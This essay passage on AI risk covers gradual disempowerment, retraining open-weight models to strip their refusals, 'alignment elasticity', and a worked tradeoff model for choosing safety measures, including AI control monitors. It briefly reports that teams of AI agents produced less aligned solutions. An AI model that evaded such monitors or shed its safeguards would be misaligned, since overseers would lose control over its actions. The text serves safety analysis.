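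*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the argument about selection to people's ability to inspect AI systems. An AI that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors reduces human control over those successors, even if it isn't trying to. OpenAI's release of a more capable but less monitorable model fits this pattern, although the company also increased its monitoring. Hendrycks doesn't think selection makes this outcome inevitable. He proposes designing AI systems' motivations carefully, limiting what the systems can do, and creating institutions that encourage cooperation. He therefore supports training good dispositions, but doesn't expect it to work without outside pressure on developers that skip it.

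### Losing influence to obedient AI

There are dangers besides an unaligned rival. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy and other parts of society through incremental AI development, without hostile AI or any single leap in capability.

Suppose every company's AI obeys its owner. One company replaces its purchasing staff with AI because competitors that have done so charge lower prices. Later it removes the managers who review the AI's decisions, because waiting for them costs too much. Every system has followed its instructions, but eventually few people understand the business well enough to change its direction. An owner who wanted to keep the managers would have to accept higher costs than competitors.

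Training each model better wouldn't remove this pressure and could increase it, since companies delegate more readily to AI they trust. Anthropic has found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents, so testing models one at a time can miss problems that arise when they work together.

The argument holds only if the process continues long enough to become hard to reverse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they combine gradual disempowerment with the assumption that AI will progress without interruption. Progress might stall, or job losses might turn voters against further automation. Either could give people a chance to regain influence, if they still had the skills and political power to use it. Kulveit and colleagues think preventing disempowerment will take international coordination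 and regulation. Well-trained models could help by giving citizens honest advice, but they can't make companies keep people in charge.

### Retrained open-weight models

Anyone can train an open-weight model further, which may undo the developer's careful training. Refusal takes few examples to teach, so it may be similarly easy to remove. The developer can't correct copies that people have already downloaded, and a filter on its servers doesn't affect a model running elsewhere.

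Behaviour learned earlier in training might be harder to remove. Tice and colleagues cite research on "alignment elasticity", the tendency of language models to resist later training and return to behaviour they learned in pretraining. In their experiments, the benefits of text about well-behaved AI lasted through ordinary post-training. But that post-training was meant to make the model helpful and safe, and deliberately training it to misbehave would be a much harder test. Elasticity could also make a careful developer's job harder, if good behaviour added late in training fades and bad behaviour from pretraining returns.

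Good default behaviour still protects people from accidents, because most users won't retrain a model to make it dangerous. It offers little protection against a determined group with the skill to do so. Defenders therefore have to prepare for open-weight models without safeguards. These models trail the frontier by a few months, which gives defenders some time to prepare.

### Choosing safety measures under different pressures

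The value of a safety method depends on who might use it. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats developers as giving up some usefulness for safety. In this model, both of Christiano's responses to the alignment tax, reducing it and accepting it, make AI safer, but how much each helps depends on the developer.

One kind of developer takes the risks seriously but fears what will happen if it waits. Suppose that its AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it proceeds now. There is also a 10 percent chance that a less careful rival gets there first, with a 40 percent risk. The total risk is

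0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 40% = 22%

If a six-week delay cut the developer's own risk to 12 percent but raised the chance of losing the race to 25 percent, the total risk would fall to 19 percent, so waiting would be worthwhile. With a closer rival, the same delay might raise the chance of losing to 40 percent. The total risk would then rise to 23 percent, and the developer should proceed. A longer lead can therefore give this developer time to reduce risk. Redwood Research notes that progress in capabilities can thus lead such a developer to devote more resources to safety, although the effect is weaker than it first appears because advances spread to rivals.

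Another kind of developer sees little danger and makes only small concessions to worried employees. Its best choices are those that take few resources, as this example with invented figures shows.

| Measure | Slowdown | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training text about well-behaved AI | 0.5% | 1 percentage point |
| Monitoring of agents that use tools | 2% | 3 points |
| Six-week delay each year | 12% | 6 points |
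| Detailed public safety report | 0.5% | 0.1 points |

A developer willing to slow down by 15 percent can take every measure on the list. One that accepts only 2.5 percent should choose the training text and the monitoring, which together provide 4 of the 10.1 points. If monitoring slowed development half as much, this developer could add another measure. Halving the slowdown from the six-week delay wouldn't change its decision, because that slowdown would still be far above its limit.

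Employees who understand the risks can ask for the most effective measures, but outside pressure may lead to worse choices. A developer that mainly wants to satisfy the public might publish a report and skip writing training text, even if the text would cost the same and reduce risk ten times as much. Redwood Research thinks such cases may matter more than those in which developers choose safety measures efficiently. People trying to influence a reluctant developer have to consider which measures others will support and can verify.

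A developer can easily claim that its model has good values, but outsiders have trouble checking, which is a disadvantage of relying on trained dispositions. Redwood Research has favoured AI control, meaning safeguards designed to prevent harm even if a model is misaligned, partly because outsiders can evaluate it more reliably. For instance, they can have a model attempt a forbidden action and see whether a monitor catches it.
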